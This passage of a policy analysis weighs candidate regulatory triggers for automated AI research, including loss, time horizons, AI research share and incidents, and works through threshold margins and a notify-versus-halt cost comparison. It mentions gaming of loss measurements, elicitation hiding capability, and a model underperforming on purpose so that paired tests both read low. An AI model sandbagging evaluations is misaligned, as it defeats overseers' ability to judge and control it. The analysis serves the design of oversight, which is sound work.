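Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but a subtler version might give one token in a thousand a probability of 1 in 10^30. This would add about 0.07 to the average loss, more than three times the width of Pachocki's window. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to undo any sabotage. They admit that what counts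 as gaming may be unclear, since a company might have honest reasons to train a model on something other than predicting the next token.

They still favour the proposal, though less than some alternatives. One of their main reservations is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could catch up very quickly if the limit on training were later loosened or a company broke it. This objection hardly applies to a duty to notify, because a company that only has to send a notice has little reason to leave its discoveries unused.

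The proposal's weakest part is its link to harm. Pachocki wrote that he doesn't know what capabilities the window will bring. According to Larsen and colleagues' summary, he also lists as a weakness that the proposal is detached from evaluations people can act on. The measurement is also in some doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

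### Time horizons, research share and incidents

A time horizon is a closer measure than loss of the ability people fear, and a minister could explain its unit to the public. However, its error intervals are wide, its results depend on the tester's effort, and its tasks resemble engineering more than invention. Most of these faults bias the result in a known direction or have a roughly known size, so a regulator can allow for them with a margin.

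AI's share of research work is more direct still, because it describes what is happening inside the company rather than what might happen, but it is hard to define. At Google DeepMind in October, a rule that counted authorship would have put the share above 50 percent, while a rule that counted only changes made without human help would have put it at about 12 percent. The share of code also understates change as it nears 100 percent. When a company goes from 90 percent to 99, the figure rises by only a tenth, even though the share written by people falls from 10 percent to 1.

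Lorica argues that the amount of development work AI does deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. That is probably true when the amount is used as a check on other indicators, but using it as the sole trigger would encourage the kind of relabelling that Westover and Sheffield tried to prevent.

A trigger based on incidents doesn't depend on eliciting a model's capabilities, but for automated research the usual kinds of incident may come too late. A regulator could instead define an event inside the research process, such as the first large training run that AI designed and started without a person's approval. A developer could get around this definition by having someone click "approve" without reading anything, so the rule would have to specify what approval involves.

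The ratings below are rough judgments about each candidate as a trigger for automated AI research.

| Candidate | Defined quantity | Link to harm | Timely | Hard to distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good | Poor | Good, before training | Fair |
| Pretraining loss | Good, with a shared text | Poor | Good, during training | Poor without auditors |
| Time horizon | Fair, if the rule fixes the protocol | Fair | Fair | Poor without outside testers |
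| AI's share of research work | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair, if auditors see the logs |
| Defined incidents | Fair | Good | Often late | Fair, because companies may not report |

None of the five measures has every property a binding trigger would need. Compute and loss do best on the other properties but have the weakest link to harm. For any of the five, a regulator can write a rule for handling missing data.

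### A worked trigger

The trigger in this example is illustrative. Suppose a government wants its response to be in place before any model reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. That figure plays the part of the analytical limit in a reactor, and no evidence shows that harm begins there. The threshold for a declaration has to be lower, to allow for four things:

- The test may be wrong by a factor of 2.
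- Weak elicitation may hide a factor of 1.5.
- The horizon may grow by a factor of 1.8 in the three months before the next test.
- It may grow by a further factor of 1.5 during the two months that the government needs to respond.

The growth factors assume that horizons double every 3.6 months. Growth and error both multiply the horizon, so the allowances multiply too:

2 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 8.1

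160 / 8.1 = 19.8 hours

To see why the threshold has to be so low, suppose a model scores 19 hours, just below the threshold for a declaration. Its true horizon could be 19 × 2 × 1.5 = 57 hours. By the next test, the horizon of the developer's best model could be about 103 hours. The developer would then make a declaration, and by the time the government had responded, the horizon would be about 154 hours, just inside the limit.

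Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached 27 hours in November 2026, so a developer would already have had to declare under this rule. On a smooth trend, the best models would have crossed 20 hours about a month and a half earlier. If the 27-hour reading were exactly right, they would still have been about nine months away from the 160-hour limit.

Combining the allowances as a root-sum-of-squares would not help much to shrink the margin, because that method works for errors that are random and independent. Only the allowance for measurement error is mostly random, while weak elicitation and growth both push the true horizon above the reading.

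Changing the inputs one at a time can move the threshold a long way.

| Change | Combined factor | Threshold | Would 27 hours require a declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 20 hours | Yes |
| Measurement error of 1.5 instead of 2 | 6.1 | 26 hours | Yes, narrowly |
| Tests every month instead of every three | 5.4 | 30 hours | No |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 4.9 | 33 hours | No |
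| A response that takes six months | 17.3 | 9 hours | Yes |
| Elicitation hides a factor of 7 | 37.8 | 4 hours | Yes |
| A limit of 320 hours | 8.1 | 40 hours | No |

Testing every month raises the threshold by half without any improvement in the test, as long as the developer doesn't rush the work. A faster response also raises the threshold, and it is the only input that a government fully controls. The elicitation factor can lower the threshold the most. Larger budgets added a factor of about 7 on AISI's cyber tasks, and there is no strong reason to think that research tasks must be less sensitive to budget.

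The threshold also depends on the pace of progress, which no law can set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to revise the values and the metrics. For this trigger, a legislature could enact the limit and the method of calculation and let a regulator publish the resulting number, much as the NRC lets a plant with an approved method revise its own setpoints. Developers would then know the number before the test, and the regulator could not adjust it to suit a particular result.

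### False and missed declarations

The error rates of this trigger depend on assumptions that a regulator would have to test. Suppose the factor of 2 is a 95 percent interval and errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. A test taken when the true horizon is just above 59 hours is the last one that leaves enough time, because five months of growth will take the horizon past 160 hours. If elicitation understates that model's horizon by a factor of 1.5, the typical reading is about 40 hours, and readings will fall below the 20-hour threshold only about 2.5 percent of the time. If the factor is 3, the typical reading is about 20 hours, and the trigger will miss the model about half the time.

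The same caution also causes false alarms. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours that loses nothing to weak elicitation will trigger a declaration about half the time. The limit is then still nearly 11 months away, although the testing interval and the response together take only five months. A government that prepared for an emergency on that basis would have a long wait, and might be slower to prepare the next time.

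Westover and Sheffield accept a similar bias in their own definition. They would rather count some harmless work as improving capabilities than overlook work that speeds up AI. They note that a definition covering everything an AI company does would meet all their basic requirements, but they reject it, partly because it would leave companies no exempt computing power for safety work. A trigger that required a declaration for every model would likewise never miss a dangerous one, but it wouldn't help the government identify which models were dangerous. People also learn to ignore a signal that is always on, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe below the relief valve.

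### Matching the indicator to the consequence

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the consequences of each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator will assess 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A weak indicator and a strong one each flag 9 of the dangerous models. The weak indicator also flags 30 percent of the other 90, which makes 27 false declarations, while the strong one flags only 2 percent of them, or about 2 models.

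With the weak indicator, only a quarter of the declarations are true. If a declaration causes losses of C and a true one avoids expected damage of B, declarations are worth having when the share that are true exceeds C / B.

| Consequence | Cost of each declaration | Damage avoided if true | Share that must be true | Weak indicator (25 percent true) | Strong indicator (83 percent true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
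| Notifying the government | $1 million | $100 million | 1 percent | Worth it | Worth it |
| Halting work | $1 billion | $3 billion | 33 percent | Not worth it | Worth it |

Halting work each time the weak indicator led to a declaration would mean 36 halts, which would cost $36 billion and avoid $27 billion of damage. Using the same 36 declarations only for notification would cost $36 million and avoid $900 million of damage. Replacing the weak indicator with the strong one removes about 25 false declarations, saving $25 million if each is a notice and $25 billion if each is a halt. A regulator would therefore save money by spending $100 million on a better test only if declarations triggered halts.

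The example leaves out some effects that are hard to quantify. A company has far more reason to distort a reading that could trigger a halt than one that only requires a notice, so an indicator that is strong when little depends on it may become weak when it can trigger a halt. Notices take the company little effort, but somebody in government has to read them.

A regulator without a strong indicator could combine weak ones. Suppose a second indicator catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models and goes off for 20 percent of the rest, with errors independent of the first's. If a notification is required when either goes off, the pair catches 98 percent of dangerous models on average, and about 20 percent of the notifications are true, far above the 1 percent needed for notification. If work stops only when both go off, 57 percent of the halts are justified, which is above the 33 percent needed for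 a halt. The first indicator did not reach that level alone.

However, the stricter rule misses nearly 3 of the 10 dangerous models. Most of those would already have produced a notification, so officials would be watching them and could look for other evidence. Nuclear plants use an Alert in much the same way.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Two time horizons from the same programme share tasks and methods, and two scores from the same model would both be too low if it underperformed on purpose. Pairing a time horizon with outside auditors' measurements of how fast the company's research is moving would be better, since the two depend on different evidence. A rule could require notification when the horizon passes 20 hours, and a halt only if the auditors also find that progress has sped up sharply and the safeguards are not ready.

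The EU's compute threshold shows that a crude indicator can be useful when the consequences of crossing it are modest. Measurement error is not a serious problem, but compute is only weakly linked to harm, and the false-alarm rate rises with every generation of models. The threshold still gives the Commission an early list of companies to watch. If crossing 10^25 operations had meant stopping the training run, the law would have halted models no more capable than GPT-4.
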